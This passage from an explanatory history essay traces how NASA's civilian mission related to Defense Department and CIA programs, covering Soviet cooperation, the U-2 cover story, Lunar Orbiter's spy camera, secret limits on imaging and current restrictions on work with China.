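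This gave the laboratory a better military case than Dyna-Soar had ever had, but it was expensive, and the Vietnam War was straining the defense budget. It also competed with the CIA's planned successor to CORONA for money inside the National Reconnaissance Office. It was too conspicuous for a spy satellite, and Vice President Hubert Humphrey complained that it could not fly without the television newsman Walter Cronkite looking over everyone's shoulder. The Nixon administration canceled it in 1969.

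NASA's Gemini program helped end Dyna-Soar, but the Manned Orbiting Laboratory was cancelled mainly because of automatic satellites and the Vietnam War. In Day's account, the Air Force searched for more than a decade without finding a cost-effective military reason to put people in orbit.

### Waste or insurance?

McNamara was the leading critic of duplication. In May 1963 he told Vice President Lyndon Johnson that the country was spreading its engineers across too many organizations, and that waste in the space program threatened national security. A joint group of NASA and Defense planners had already predicted that the shortage of scientists and engineers would be worst in 1964.

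The same group had tried to plan one fleet of large rockets for both agencies. It had ten members from NASA and nine from Defense. Its work in the second half of 1961 took the equivalent of about 150 full-time people. Both agencies distanced themselves from the results, and by the time the report came out in September 1962, NASA and Defense were plainly going to develop separate rockets.

NASA and the Pentagon were rivals, but they also needed different things. NASA was developing hydrogen-fueled rockets to lift enormous loads to the moon. McNamara told Johnson that hydrogen was probably of little military use because it was so hard to store and handle, and Defense relied on its Titan III instead. Although McNamara disliked duplication more than any other official did, he estimated that only $600 million to $675 million of the $5.7 billion NASA wanted for 1964, a little over a tenth, would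 go to work with military value.

Brooks had argued the opposite in 1961, crediting American progress to a variety of approaches. The civilian program later adopted the design of the military's separate weather satellites, which supports his view. Day generally criticizes the overlap between the programs but treats these satellites as a case where duplication was useful.

Vega had no such benefit. Charyk knew what NASA was planning when he ordered the military weather satellites, but NASA signed the Vega contracts without knowing that an alternative existed, so it could not decide whether a second upper stage was worth $16 million as insurance. Removing duplication also carried risks, as the Air Force later found when it came to depend on NASA's Space Shuttle.

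## What did NASA's duty to publish produce?

NASA announced its launches, let the public see its failures and published most of its research. It also gave foreign scientists data, rocket launches and an American partner outside the military. The duty to publish supported these practices, but some of them came from the International Geophysical Year and others from arguments inside NASA. Civilian control alone does not explain them, because the Atomic Energy Commission was also civilian and kept far more of its work secret.

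### Launches in public

The Army and the Air Force said nothing publicly about a launch until the rocket had left the pad, a rule called "fire in the tail." Even then, according to Popular Science's *NASA's (Un)Censored Moonwalkers*, officials gave only prepared statements, which were useless if the rocket failed. Television crews outside Cape Canaveral could see an explosion. Paul Haney, who took charge of NASA's news division in 1960, thought the rule made officials look like idiots and helped persuade NASA to drop it. NASA had had a duty to publish since 1958, so the law evidently had not settled when to tell reporters about a launch.

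On May 5, 1961, about 45 million Americans watched on television as Alan Shepard became the first American in space, according to *Suborbital Flights into Space*, a chapter in a history of the Mercury program. Because the broadcast was live, they would also have seen the rocket explode if it had. Three weeks earlier, the Soviet Union had announced Yuri Gagarin's flight only once he was in orbit. When NASA repeatedly postponed John Glenn's orbital flight in early 1962, it told reporters why, and the *Wall Street Journal* praised its candor.

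NASA also did much of the reporters' work for them. The Marginalian (2014) describes NASA supplying background papers, newsreels and finished radio programs with interviews and sound effects. This material was publicity as well as disclosure, and NASA limited what the astronauts could say. The Mercury astronauts sold their personal stories to *LIFE* under an exclusive contract that let them discuss their private lives but not their missions.

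NASA could keep internal problems quiet more easily than failures on the launch pad. In January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed three Apollo astronauts. NASA's review board published a long and critical report that April. But in late 1965 Samuel Phillips, the Air Force general who ran Apollo for NASA, had written a harsh review of the company building the spacecraft, and NASA had not released it. Senator Walter Mondale heard about the review from outside the agency and asked about it at a hearing in February 1967, but NASA officials did not acknowledge it. The duty to publish helped little here because nobody outside NASA could enforce it, and Congress could ask only for documents it knew about.

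The press policy outlasted Apollo. Goldstein, in *The Space Shuttle's return to flight*, counts 3,000 journalists from more than 20 countries at the first shuttle mission after Columbia was lost in 2003.

### Reports and data

NASA continued NACA's practice of issuing technical reports, and its online server now lists hundreds of thousands of reports and papers. Section 206 of the Space Act, as reproduced by NASA, also required the agency to report to Congress twice a year. Every January the President had to report on the space work of all agencies, including the Defense Department, and say where that work had failed to meet the Act's objectives. These reports left out classified information unless the President had released it.

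The Act also required NASA to involve the scientific community in planning what its spacecraft would measure. University groups built many of the instruments, as Van Allen's group had done for Explorer 1. An instrument's team usually had first use of its data for a limited time, after which other scientists could have them. In 1966 NASA set up the National Space Science Data Center in Maryland to keep the data and supply copies.

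Much of this practice was older than NASA. The Geophysical Year's organizers had expected participants to share their results and publish them openly, and NASA's scientists continued to do so. The military objected in particular to the release of data from precise satellite tracking. Scientists could use the data to work out the shape of the Earth and the distances between continents, which would also help a missile crew aim at a distant city. Military officials thought a potential enemy should have to do that work for itself. The scientists considered the measurements unclassified science, and the phrase "practicable and appropriate" did not settle the disagreement.

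### Partners abroad

NASA needed ground stations in countries around the world to follow a spacecraft and talk to its crew, because a satellite in low orbit passes out of a station's view within minutes. For Mercury it put stations in Mexico, Nigeria, Zanzibar, Australia and Spain's Canary Islands, among other places. Governments that might have refused an American military base could more easily accept a civilian station whose purpose NASA was willing to explain.

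Despite the civilian label, opponents of the station in Zanzibar suspected that it had something to do with missiles, and after the 1964 revolution the new government made the United States remove it. The suspicion had some basis, since NASA's separate satellite tracking network also followed Defense Department spacecraft.

In 1959 the United States offered to launch other countries' scientific instruments. Britain supplied the experiments for Ariel 1, which NASA built and launched in April 1962, and Canada built Alouette 1, which NASA launched that September. NASA generally made such agreements for one project at a time. Each country paid for its own part, so neither became the other's customer. Both had to make the scientific results available, but NASA did not have to give away its rocket designs to launch a foreign satellite.

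American military work in space still affected these partners. In July 1962 the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission exploded a nuclear weapon high above the Pacific, and the radiation damaged Ariel 1 less than three months after its launch.

### The agreement with the Soviet Union

On March 7, 1962, President Kennedy wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposing joint work in space. In the letter, which the National Security Archive holds, he suggested that each country provide a tracking station on the other's territory and that the host's technicians run it. He also proposed that each launch a satellite to map the Earth's magnetic field.

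Hugh Dryden, by then NASA's deputy administrator, negotiated with Anatoli Blagonravov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Dryden did not know whether the White House wanted cooperation or propaganda, so he asked a State Department official, who assured him that Kennedy would go as far as the Soviets would. According to Ezell and Ezell's *The Partnership*, NASA's history of the two countries' first joint spaceflight, Dryden's position helped him. When Blagonravov brought up nuclear tests and spy satellites, Dryden replied that his authority covered only technical matters, which a general could not have said so easily.

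The two men agreed in Geneva on June 8 to three projects, which an official summary in the CIA's files describes. The agreement left out Kennedy's tracking stations. The countries would exchange weather data from satellites and eventually coordinate the launches of weather satellites. They would launch satellites to map Earth's magnetic field and combine the results with measurements from the ground. They would also use Echo II, a large American balloon satellite, to reflect radio signals between ground stations.

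Their governments confirmed the agreement in letters dated October 18 and 30, with the Cuban missile crisis in between. Kennedy halted further action until the crisis was over, which delayed the announcement until December. The following March, Dryden and Blagonravov met in Rome to work out the details. The Department of the Air Force's *Dryden-Blagonravov Talks* (1963), a memorandum now in the National Reconnaissance Office's public files, reports that an Air Force lieutenant colonel had helped write the American position paper, so the military had a say in what Dryden, a civilian, offered.

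NASA launched the Echo II balloon in January 1964, using the Agena B stage that the Air Force had once concealed from it. Soviet observatories photographed the balloon inflating and sent NASA the results. They sent no radar data, which NASA would have valued most but the Soviets had never promised. In 34 radio tests, a British station at Jodrell Bank bounced signals off the balloon to an observatory near Gorki, which received them but did not transmit anything back.

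The weather project depended on speed because, according to the Air Force memorandum, forecasters could use satellite data only within six hours of the observation. The two countries set up a cable link between Moscow and Suitland, Maryland, nicknamed the "cold line" to distinguish it from the emergency hot line. *The Partnership* dates the first transmissions to October 1964. The Office of Technology Assessment's *History of U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space* (1985), written for Congress, says the line was long inactive before Soviet data began arriving later in the decade, and that the data came late and were worse than American scientists had expected.

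In the magnetic project, the two sides exchanged measurements from ground observatories but none from satellites. They also agreed in 1964 to publish a joint work on space medicine, which did not appear until 1975. Dryden told Congress in March 1965 that the whole effort was "limited coordination of programs and exchange of information rather than true cooperation." The Soviets had turned down every proposal that would have let Americans see Soviet equipment.

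Dryden blamed Soviet secrecy about rockets and spacecraft. The Office of Technology Assessment attributes this secrecy to the lack of a clear division between civilian and military space work in the Soviet Union, where almost any detail about a scientific satellite might also reveal something about a missile. Poor Soviet data processing contributed, and so did politics, because the Soviet government wanted progress on disarmament first. Arnold Frutkin, who ran NASA's international programs, doubted that scientists could ever keep technical cooperation separate from their governments' policies. The exchanges improved when relations did, which supports his view. In January 1971 NASA and the Soviet Academy announced an agreement to swap moon samples and improve the weather exchange. NASA published the agreement's text that March in *U.S.-Soviet Agreement* (1971).

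A civilian agency therefore made the talks possible, but it could not make the Soviet side open. The nearest approach to that openness came after the Soviet Union dissolved. In the 1990s, American astronauts lived on the Russian space station Mir, and a joint plan covered press conferences, photographs and status reports. After Mir had a fire and a collision in 1997, reporters began to get better access in Moscow than in Houston in some ways, according to NASA's account of its press work there.

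### Was NASA open because it was civilian?

The Atomic Energy Commission is the best test. Congress created it in 1946 to take nuclear work away from the Army, after an argument about military control much like the one over space. Its commissioners were civilians, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nearly everything about nuclear weapons, the production of their fuel and nuclear power "restricted data." This information was secret from the moment anyone produced it until the commission decided that publishing it would do no harm, whereas NASA's default was to release information.

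The comparison is imperfect because the commission made nuclear weapons and NASA did not. But the commission's own work suggests the same conclusion. It paid for particle physics at Brookhaven, a laboratory in New York, whose scientists published in ordinary journals, while its weapons designers at Los Alamos worked in secret. In 1954 Congress relaxed the rules on nuclear power so that private companies could build reactors and the government could share the technology abroad. Civilians were in charge of all these programs, but the danger of the subject and the rule Congress had set for it differed from one program to the next.

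NACA is useful evidence too, since it was just as civilian as NASA and still kept much of its work secret.

ARPA, which was part of the Pentagon, also paid for much open research. In the early 1960s it financed a network of about 120 identical earthquake-recording stations in some 60 countries, because seismologists needed better records to tell underground nuclear tests from earthquakes. Any scientist could use the recordings, and they became important evidence that the continents move. From 1969 the engineers building ARPA's computer network, a forerunner of the internet, circulated their technical notes freely. Unlike NASA, ARPA had no duty to publish, but it allowed publication because university researchers expected it and because the work went faster when many people could criticize it.

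ARPA's openness was less secure, however. The seismologists and computer engineers could publish as freely as NASA's scientists, but they had no statute to cite if the Pentagon told them to stop. They depended on managers who could change their minds and on a department that had to justify its research as military. In 1969 Congress barred the Defense Department from paying for research without a direct relationship to a military function.

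Rich Jurek, who has written about NASA's publicity, says in Astronomy's *Marketing the Moon* that the public would not have felt as involved in a moon program run like a military one. He is probably right about a program run by the Air Force of 1960. But a military launch could be public when the White House insisted, as the Navy's televised Vanguard failure had already shown.

Civilian status probably mattered most abroad, where foreign governments had to explain to their citizens why Americans were building a station in their country. In the United States, the legal default and the subject of the research seem to have mattered more than civilian status.

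### Limits on unclassified work

Export controls restrict the transfer of certain equipment and technical knowledge to foreigners, even when the information is unclassified. Showing a controlled design to a foreign engineer inside the United States can count as an export. In 1999 the government put satellites and their parts under the same strict rules as weapons, which made even routine work with allied scientists slow and legally risky. It moved many of these items back to looser rules in 2014.

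The main protection for open science is the fundamental research exclusion, which exempts research meant for open publication. *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research* (Zhang, 2026) notes that some agencies have narrowed the exclusion in recent years.

Officials had some basis for worrying about leaks. In a Cold War estimate that the National Archives has released, intelligence analysts predicted that joint space programs, even those with allies, would pass more sensitive American technology to the Soviet Union, which would use it in military systems. The analysts also acknowledged that the Soviets already got a vast amount directly from American sources. Restricting joint projects would have left those routes open.

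In March 2013, Representative Frank Wolf of Virginia demanded that NASA take down its public technical documents until it had checked them for export-controlled information. NASA closed its report server for several weeks, cutting off online access to reports that libraries had held on paper for decades.

Wolf had already persuaded Congress to restrict NASA's dealings with China. Since 2011, the Wolf Amendment has barred NASA and the White House science office from spending money to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way with China" (quoted in Payload's *A Debate on the Wolf Amendment*) or with any Chinese-owned company. Congress renewed it in January 2026.

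Northwestern University's *NASA Compliance Updates* explains what this means for a researcher with a NASA grant:

| Activity under a NASA grant | Generally allowed? |
|---|---|
| Writing a paper with authors from only the United States and China | No |
| Writing a paper with authors from the United States, China and a third country | Yes |
| Using Chinese data that anyone can download | Yes |
| Signing an agreement with a Chinese institution to get data | No |
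| Sending NASA-funded data directly to a colleague at a Chinese university | No |
| Employing a Chinese citizen who has no ties to a Chinese institution | Yes |
| Employing an American who is also on the faculty of a Chinese university | No |

NASA can therefore put a data set on a public website, where a scientist in Beijing may download it, but the American who produced it may not send it to that scientist. This restriction makes more sense as a way to prevent working relationships, in which people also pass on skills and unpublished ideas, than as a way to keep the data from China. The third-country exception is hard to defend on security grounds, because adding one Canadian author doesn't stop people from passing on those skills and ideas.

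In September 2025 NASA went beyond the amendment and began to bar Chinese citizens, including those with valid American visas, from its buildings, materials and computer networks. SpaceDaily's *NASA blocks Chinese citizens from working on space programs* (2025) reports that they could previously contribute as contractors or students, but not as staff. AIP's *The Week of Sept. 15, 2025* (2025), a science policy newsletter, cites anonymous sources who said that people lost access to computer systems and meetings from September 5. NASA confirmed the policy but would not say how many people it affected.

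The amendment's restrictions depend on where a person works, while those in NASA's new policy depend on citizenship. As of 2026, Northwestern still tells its researchers that Chinese students without Chinese affiliations can work on NASA-funded projects. Such a student can apparently still do the research on campus but may not be able to enter a NASA laboratory or log in to its network.

Astronomers face a similar partial restriction. Cowing (2026), in *JWST Cycle 6 Call for Proposals Policy Update [China]*, reproduces the rules for the next round of observing time on the James Webb Space Telescope. Under these rules, a team based only in China, or only in China and the United States, can still compete for time but gets no American funding if it wins.

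Congress has been pressing for stricter enforcement. In February 2026 the chairs of the House China committee and the Senate Judiciary Committee asked NASA for records of its grants back to 2015 and questioned whether it was complying with the amendment. In May the White House budget office proposed a much wider rule for grants across the federal government. Zhang explains that it would cover collaborations with many countries besides China, and multinational projects as well as bilateral ones. A presidential appointee could grant exceptions. Stand Up for Science, an advocacy group, argues that the restrictions could also disqualify federally funded research from the exclusion that protects it from export controls.

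In September Congress blocked the budget office from issuing the rule until December 11, 2026, according to AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal from a biologists' association. The National Science Foundation has dropped the parts of its own draft policy that were based only on the proposed rule, but other agencies are still adding parts of it to theirs. If the rule takes effect as proposed, adding a Canadian author will no longer make a paper with Chinese colleagues acceptable under a NASA grant.

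## How much secret work did NASA take part in?

NASA took part in secret work from its first months, though this seems to have been a small share of its work. It lent its name to a CIA spy plane, sent a spy-satellite camera to the moon, helped the CIA study Soviet spacecraft and let intelligence officials limit how sharp its pictures of the Earth could be.

Most of the evidence comes from records the government kept classified for decades. *Spies and Shuttles*, by the historian James David (2015), describes NASA's dealings with the Defense Department and the CIA, and the National Security Archive has posted more than 50 of the documents he collected. The CIA (1992) wrote a secret history of the U-2 spy plane and later released much of it. Hall's *SAMOS to the Moon*, written for the National Reconnaissance Office, traces the history of the lunar camera.

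| Secret work | Dates | NASA's partners | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover story for the U-2 | 1956–1960, begun by NACA | CIA and Air Force | CIA |
| Advice on cover stories for later spy aircraft | From 1962 | CIA and other intelligence agencies | David |
| Help in analyzing Soviet missiles and spacecraft | 1962 to the 1980s | CIA | David |
| Spy-satellite camera for Lunar Orbiter | 1963–1967 | National Reconnaissance Office | Hall |
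| UPWARD, a backup camera for mapping the moon | 1964–1967 | National Reconnaissance Office | David |
| Limits on the sharpness of Earth images | From 1965 | National Reconnaissance Office | David |
| Review of astronauts' photographs before release | 1965–1975 | CIA and other intelligence agencies | David |
| Limits on releasing ocean measurements | 1975–1977 | Defense Department | David |

### The weather plane

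The CIA built the U-2 to photograph the Soviet Union from about 70,000 feet. Its glider-like wings and odd landing gear would attract attention at foreign bases, so in February 1956 Richard Bissell, who ran the project, began looking for a cover story for sending it abroad. He chose weather research by NACA. Hugh Dryden, then NACA's director, discussed the plan with the CIA and the Air Force's weather service in March. On May 7 NACA announced that Air Force weather crews would fly a new Lockheed plane to study the jet stream, clouds and cosmic rays at up to 55,000 feet. The first U-2 unit went overseas as the "1st Weather Reconnaissance Squadron, Provisional."

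The story was partly true. CIA director Allen Dulles testified in *Statement by Mr. Allen W. Dulles to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee* (1960) that U-2s had gathered weather data, including photographs looking down into the eye of a typhoon. He said this work gave the project "natural cover."

In June 1956 Killian and Edwin Land, who had both advised Eisenhower on the project, proposed that if a plane was lost, the United States should instead admit to the flights and explain that it was guarding against surprise attack. According to the CIA's history, officials put the idea aside for further thought, "which it never received." Bissell's staff planned to keep to the weather story even if the Soviets captured a pilot.

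On May 1, 1960, a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 near Sverdlovsk, deep inside the Soviet Union. CIA officials were sure the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, could not have survived. On May 3 NASA, which had inherited the cover story from NACA, announced that a weather plane was missing on a flight inside Turkey and that its pilot had reported oxygen trouble. The CIA had added the oxygen trouble to explain any wreckage on Soviet territory, since an unconscious pilot might have drifted across the border.

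Khrushchev announced on May 5 that his forces had shot down a spy plane, but he deliberately said nothing about the pilot. He later wrote that he expected the Americans to keep repeating their story as long as they thought Powers was dead. They did so on May 5, when a press release by NASA (1960) again described weather research and the State Department supported it. On May 6 the government showed reporters a U-2 at NASA's flight center in California. According to NASA (2009), workers had quickly painted it in NASA markings and given it a fictitious NASA serial number. The next day Khrushchev revealed that Powers was alive and had admitted to spying.

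On May 11, Eisenhower took responsibility for the flight. At a summit in Paris five days later, Khrushchev demanded an apology, Eisenhower refused, and the meeting collapsed.

### What it cost NASA

On May 12, NASA's Administrator, Keith Glennan, wrote in his diary that NASA had been "clobbered" a bit but that he felt "somewhat relaxed" about it (NASA, 2023). He thought the United States had spoken too soon. By May 17 he was less comfortable and feared that other countries now saw the United States as one more nation that preached morality but did not practice it.

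The U-2 affair may be why NASA missed an early chance to work with the Soviet Union. On May 4, Glennan and Dryden had asked senior officials to support a joint weather satellite program that Eisenhower could offer to Khrushchev. On May 9, two days after Khrushchev revealed that the Soviets had the pilot, Glennan decided that going ahead made "no sense." His diary entry does not mention the U-2, but the timing makes a connection likely. Two years later, Dryden reached an agreement with the Soviets that included weather satellites.

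Other damage was slight or brief. Glennan looked into a report that Mexico had doubts about its NASA tracking station and concluded that a newspaper reporter had wanted a dramatic story. The White House had planned to bounce a recorded message from Eisenhower about the peaceful use of space off NASA's first Echo balloon. *Washington Roundup*, a 1960 press column in the CIA's files, reported that the plans had changed since the U-2 incident. But Echo did relay a message from Eisenhower about peaceful research that August.

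At a meeting on May 31, NASA was willing to continue with the cover story for the time being, but Glennan thought the agency should end its involvement as quickly as possible. NASA withdrew that summer. The CIA's history attributes the withdrawal to the damage to NASA's reputation and NASA's hopes for international cooperation.

NASA published false information in its statements of May 3 and 5. Congress had allowed the agency to withhold classified information, but nothing in the Space Act authorized it to publish false information. Scientists who read that data are classified know that something is missing, but readers of these statements had no such warning. The statements were useful to the CIA because NASA had a reputation for openness.

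### Private help for the CIA

NASA stopped acting as a public cover but continued to advise privately on cover stories. On June 11, 1962, Dryden met CIA officials to discuss the cover story for the A-12, the plane expected to replace the U-2. Three days earlier, he had agreed in Geneva on joint space projects with Blagonravov. In 1963 the intelligence agencies set up a committee to improve their cover stories for reconnaissance craft, and Robert Seamans, NASA's associate administrator, served as a consultant.

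Most of NASA's other work with the CIA concerned Soviet technology. The Soviet Union revealed little about its space program, so NASA depended on the intelligence agencies to learn about it. The CIA offered its reports in September 1958, before NASA opened, and sent ten high-level estimates that December.

NASA's engineers could help the CIA interpret the intelligence it collected. In 1964 NASA agreed to lend two of them full-time to the CIA center that studied foreign missiles and spacecraft. The following year the two agencies agreed to set up eight advisory panels. From 1963 into the 1980s, a small group at NASA's Langley laboratory used classified photographs to build models of Soviet aircraft, missiles and spacecraft, then tested the models in wind tunnels.

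This work fits the Space Act's information-sharing provisions better than the U-2 story does, and it did not require the engineers to mislead anyone about NASA's own flights. But it made the agency a regular contributor to military intelligence, which few people outside the government would have guessed from NASA's public work.

### Discoverer and the third program

The Air Force had its own cover story to protect CORONA, the film-return satellite that Eisenhower had given to the CIA in February 1958. Bissell ran it, as he had run the U-2, with an Air Force officer as his deputy. The CIA handled the camera and secrecy, while the Air Force provided and launched the rockets and recovered the capsules. To hide the change, officials publicly canceled the Air Force's plans for a film-return satellite, then restarted the work in secret.

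Nobody could hide the launches from California, so the government called the satellites Discoverer and said they were for testing engineering and studying conditions for living things in space. To support this story, it had to run some real experiments. In June 1959 Discoverer 3 carried four mice but failed to reach orbit.

After a dozen failures, the Navy recovered a capsule from Discoverer 13 in August 1960. It contained an American flag, which officials presented to Eisenhower in front of the press. A week later, an Air Force plane caught the capsule from Discoverer 14 in midair. The film inside covered more of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights together, and the government told the public nothing about the film. The Air Force dropped the name Discoverer in early 1962, but CORONA flew for another ten years and remained secret until 1995.

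In late August 1960, around the time the first film came back, Eisenhower took Samos, the Air Force's own reconnaissance satellite, away from the regular Air Force and gave it to a civilian-led Pentagon office under Joseph Charyk. The CIA and the Air Force still disagreed over reconnaissance, including over a launch planned for 1961. On September 6, 1961, Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric established the National Reconnaissance Office in a letter to Dulles, to coordinate the two agencies' satellites and spy flights. According to the National Security Archive, the letter also called for one system of security rules to protect them.

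The office's existence was secret for 31 years. According to the National Reconnaissance Office (2024), most members of Congress did not know about it then, and saying its name outside secure rooms was a crime.

In practice the United States now had three space programs instead of the two in the Space Act. NASA ran the civilian program, the armed services ran the military one, and the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) ran the spy satellites. The government acknowledged the services' satellites even when it classified the details, but the NRO's existence was secret, so NASA had to negotiate with an office it could not publicly name.

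### A spy camera at the moon

NASA needed detailed photographs of the moon to choose safe landing sites for Apollo. Starting in 1961, its officials asked the reconnaissance office about cameras, and they settled on the Samos program's E-1, which had failed as a spy camera.

The E-1 developed its film in orbit by pressing it against a second film coated with chemicals. It then scanned the negative with a spot of light and radioed the picture to the ground in strips. But a satellite in low orbit is within range of a ground station for only a few minutes. The E-1 could not send all its pictures in that time or store them for the next pass. It also sent them without encoding, so for security it could transmit only over the United States. Charyk canceled Samos's radio cameras in September 1961.

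These problems mattered much less at the moon. A spacecraft there would be in view of stations on Earth for over half an hour on each orbit, engineers could add film storage, and the pictures did not need to be secret.

NASA and the Defense Department agreed on August 28, 1963, on how NASA could acquire and use reconnaissance cameras. An annex set the classification of about 40 kinds of information. Days later, NASA invited companies to bid on Lunar Orbiter. Eastman Kodak, which had built the E-1 reconnaissance camera, got permission from the reconnaissance office to join Boeing's bid and modified the camera with two new lenses.

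NASA chose Boeing from five bidders that December, although Boeing's price was the highest. NASA had good technical reasons. The other designs used film sensitive to solar radiation, developed it in liquid that was hard to contain in a vacuum, and had cameras that still needed work. Hall is not certain that the evaluation board knew the camera was linked to the reconnaissance office, though he thinks the board must have known of its Air Force origins. David finds the choice unsurprising given the August agreement. NASA's leaders had arranged access to such cameras before they asked for bids, so the four losing companies may not have known what they were competing against.

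All five Lunar Orbiters succeeded between August 1966 and August 1967. The first three found the landing sites, which left the other two free to photograph nearly all the rest of the moon. NASA published the pictures, so in this case a secret program produced open science. The government kept only the camera's history classified, until around 2001.

As a backup, NASA also agreed with the National Reconnaissance Office in April 1964 to prepare a sharper camera, from the GAMBIT spy satellite, for astronauts to use in orbit around the moon. The main agreement was unclassified, but it had secret annexes and the project had a secret name, UPWARD. According to the office's *Declassified Records*, the two agencies canceled the project in 1967 because four landing sites had already been certified using Lunar Orbiter and the Surveyor landers. The last three Apollo missions still carried adapted spy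 cameras, a panoramic one from the U-2 and a mapping one from CORONA.

In 1964, intelligence officials changed the original agreement because they feared that NASA could not keep the cameras secret. Under the new terms, the reconnaissance office would supply the classified equipment itself.

### How sharp a civilian picture could be

The same officials were much less comfortable when NASA pointed cameras at the Earth. An index from the National Reconnaissance Office lists an internal memorandum of April 1965 about NASA apparently intruding on Defense's functions. That August, the office and NASA agreed to limit the resolution of NASA's cameras in low orbit to about 20 meters. The agreement also restricted how steadily and precisely NASA's satellites could point and required NASA to tell the office about any work related to reconnaissance.

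David gives two reasons for the limits. Intelligence officials feared that publishing pictures of sensitive sites would revive the Soviet campaign against observation from space. They also feared that good civilian cameras would reveal what American spy satellites could do and help other countries copy or evade them.

The 20-meter rule settled a question that the Space Act had left to the President. Of the three hypothetical cameras of 1959, it would have ruled out only the one-meter camera. The rule was much clearer than the Act's phrase "primarily associated with," but it was secret, so the scientists who would have used the pictures could not challenge it.

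The officials extended their control to photographs that astronauts took by hand. NASA and the reconnaissance office checked all the pictures from the Gemini V flight of August 1965. That December, the director of the CIA arranged for the intelligence agencies to review all astronaut photography before NASA could release it, and these reviews continued until 1975. From 1968, NASA also had to submit its plans for photographic experiments before each mission. There is little evidence of what the reviewers withheld.

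In 1966 NASA and the Defense Department set up a committee to watch over NASA's plans for observing the Earth. The committee interpreted its job broadly. Within a few years it was reviewing papers for a United Nations conference and examining the technology of astronomy satellites.

Still, the government relaxed the limits in some cases. A government committee concluded in July 1966 that observing the Earth had many scientific and political benefits, and that officials could probably relax the limits if other countries did not object. In 1971 NASA got permission to put a sharper camera on Skylab, its first space station, provided that intelligence officials checked its targets and pictures. In May 1978 President Carter allowed a limit of 10 meters case by case. David thinks the probable reasons were that NASA's pictures had caused no serious protests abroad and NASA wanted to fly sharper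 cameras.

Landsat, NASA's main series of satellites for observing the land, began flying in 1972 with cameras well within the 20-meter limit. So the limit did not obviously restrict Landsat, unless its designers planned for less detailed pictures because they knew about it. By the mid-1970s the CIA was using Landsat's public pictures to estimate the Soviet wheat crop.

### When NASA refused

NASA resisted secrecy more firmly for measurements than for photographs. In 1960, NASA and the Defense Department planned a satellite program called ANNA to measure the size and shape of the Earth. The results would also help Defense aim missiles, and it wanted to classify most of them. NASA refused to take part on those terms. In December 1961, after pressure from NASA and many civilian scientists, Defense agreed to leave most of the data unclassified.

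Defense also protected its advantage by keeping most of its satellites' raw data to itself and classifying any results more accurate than NASA's satellites alone could produce. The dispute reached President Johnson in November 1968, but David found no sign that anyone resolved it.

In 1975 NASA was about to launch GEOS-3, a satellite that would measure the height of the sea surface by radar. Gravity shapes that surface, so the measurements would show how gravity varies over the oceans and help the US Navy make its submarine missiles more accurate. The Soviet Navy could use the data in the same way. The Defense Department asked NASA to encrypt the data, avoid collecting them over the waters where Soviet missile submarines operated, or delay the launch. NASA refused all three requests but agreed to restrict the release of data from those waters.

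The argument continued over Seasat-A, which was to carry a better version of the instrument. In 1976 NASA offered to change the satellite's orbit to make the data less useful for missiles. Defense refused, because the original orbit would give the Navy the best data for its own missiles. In May 1977, after new civilian leaders at Defense concluded that the data would not help the Soviets, Carter ordered NASA to release all the measurements from both satellites.

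It is unclear whether the Defense Department had been wrong before 1977 or whether its new leaders accepted more risk. But NASA restricted data for two years because of a danger that the next officials to review the question did not think existed.

NASA did worse with Seasat-A's other radar, which made images. NASA successfully resisted encryption, but it agreed to fit a device to guard against unauthorized commands, to give Defense 24 hours' notice of what the radar would image, and to restrict imaging of the United States.

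### Was NASA a screen?

Historians disagree about how much the civilian program existed to protect the secret one. Walter McDougall's *...the Heavens and the Earth* (1985) puts the legal status of spy satellites near the center of Eisenhower's space policy. In *Origins of U.S. Space Policy*, Hall calls the Geophysical Year satellite a "stalking horse" for reconnaissance satellites. The best evidence in both works is Eisenhower's overflight policy of May 1955. If the government planned its first scientific satellite partly to prepare the way for spy satellites, it could well have created a civilian agency three years later for the same purpose.

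The U-2 program supports this view, since the CIA used NACA and then NASA for their reputation as trusted scientific bodies. The secret limits on Earth images also support it, since the government imposed them partly to keep other countries from objecting to spy satellites. *NASA: The Original Secret Civilian "Space Force"* goes further and argues that NASA has resembled a military space force since its creation, though not an offensive one. It cites NASA's support for classified missions and budgets that often moved in opposite directions. The budgets seem better evidence against this claim, because they suggest two agencies competing for money.

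Day treats NASA as a real rival to the military. In his account, the Air Force had the largest ambitions in space and lost most of them to NASA. A government that wanted NASA only as a cover for secret work would hardly have given it human spaceflight and the Army's best rocket team, or spent billions on Apollo. Day accepts that the first scientific satellite had a secret purpose, and he helped to document it. The disagreement is mainly about how much that purpose explains later events.

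David takes a position between the two. He thinks Congress and the country's leaders were serious about the separation, but that NASA could not always keep to it. The agencies needed each other's equipment and knowledge, and the intelligence agencies wanted to keep NASA from exposing their secrets. Most of the cases he documents fit this explanation, including Lunar Orbiter, where the secret program helped the civilian one.

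The evidence best supports a limited version of the screen argument, that NASA made satellites easier for other countries to accept simply by doing science in public. A broader version is harder to support because Eisenhower still preferred to let Defense run the space program three days before he gave CORONA to the CIA. CORONA also kept flying as an Air Force project after NASA opened, although a scientific satellite from a civilian agency would have been a more convincing disguise.

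## Has the line held since the 1970s?

The legal line between NASA and the Defense Department has barely moved since the 1970s. But the government has twice tried to save money by serving civilian and military users with a single program, first the Space Shuttle and then a weather satellite system called NPOESS. Both times the military went back to running its own program. Military space spending was less than a third of NASA's in 1965 and has since grown to well above NASA's.

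### Why NASA needed the Air Force

In 1969 a group under Vice President Spiro Agnew proposed that NASA follow Apollo with a space station, a moon base and a landing on Mars, with a reusable Space Shuttle to supply them. President Nixon put off the station and agreed only tentatively to the Shuttle. NASA then had to justify the Shuttle largely as a cheaper way to launch satellites, many of which belonged to the military.

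By early 1970, according to Day, NASA's leaders recognized that they would probably need the Defense Department's support to get the Shuttle past the White House. The Air Force needed the Shuttle much less, because it already had its Titan rockets. Kennedy's moon deadline had strengthened Webb's position when he refused joint management of Gemini in 1963, but his successors had no such deadline. In February 1970 the two agencies set up a joint committee through which the Air Force gave NASA its requirements. The agencies agreed that the program would be unclassified and would involve other countries.

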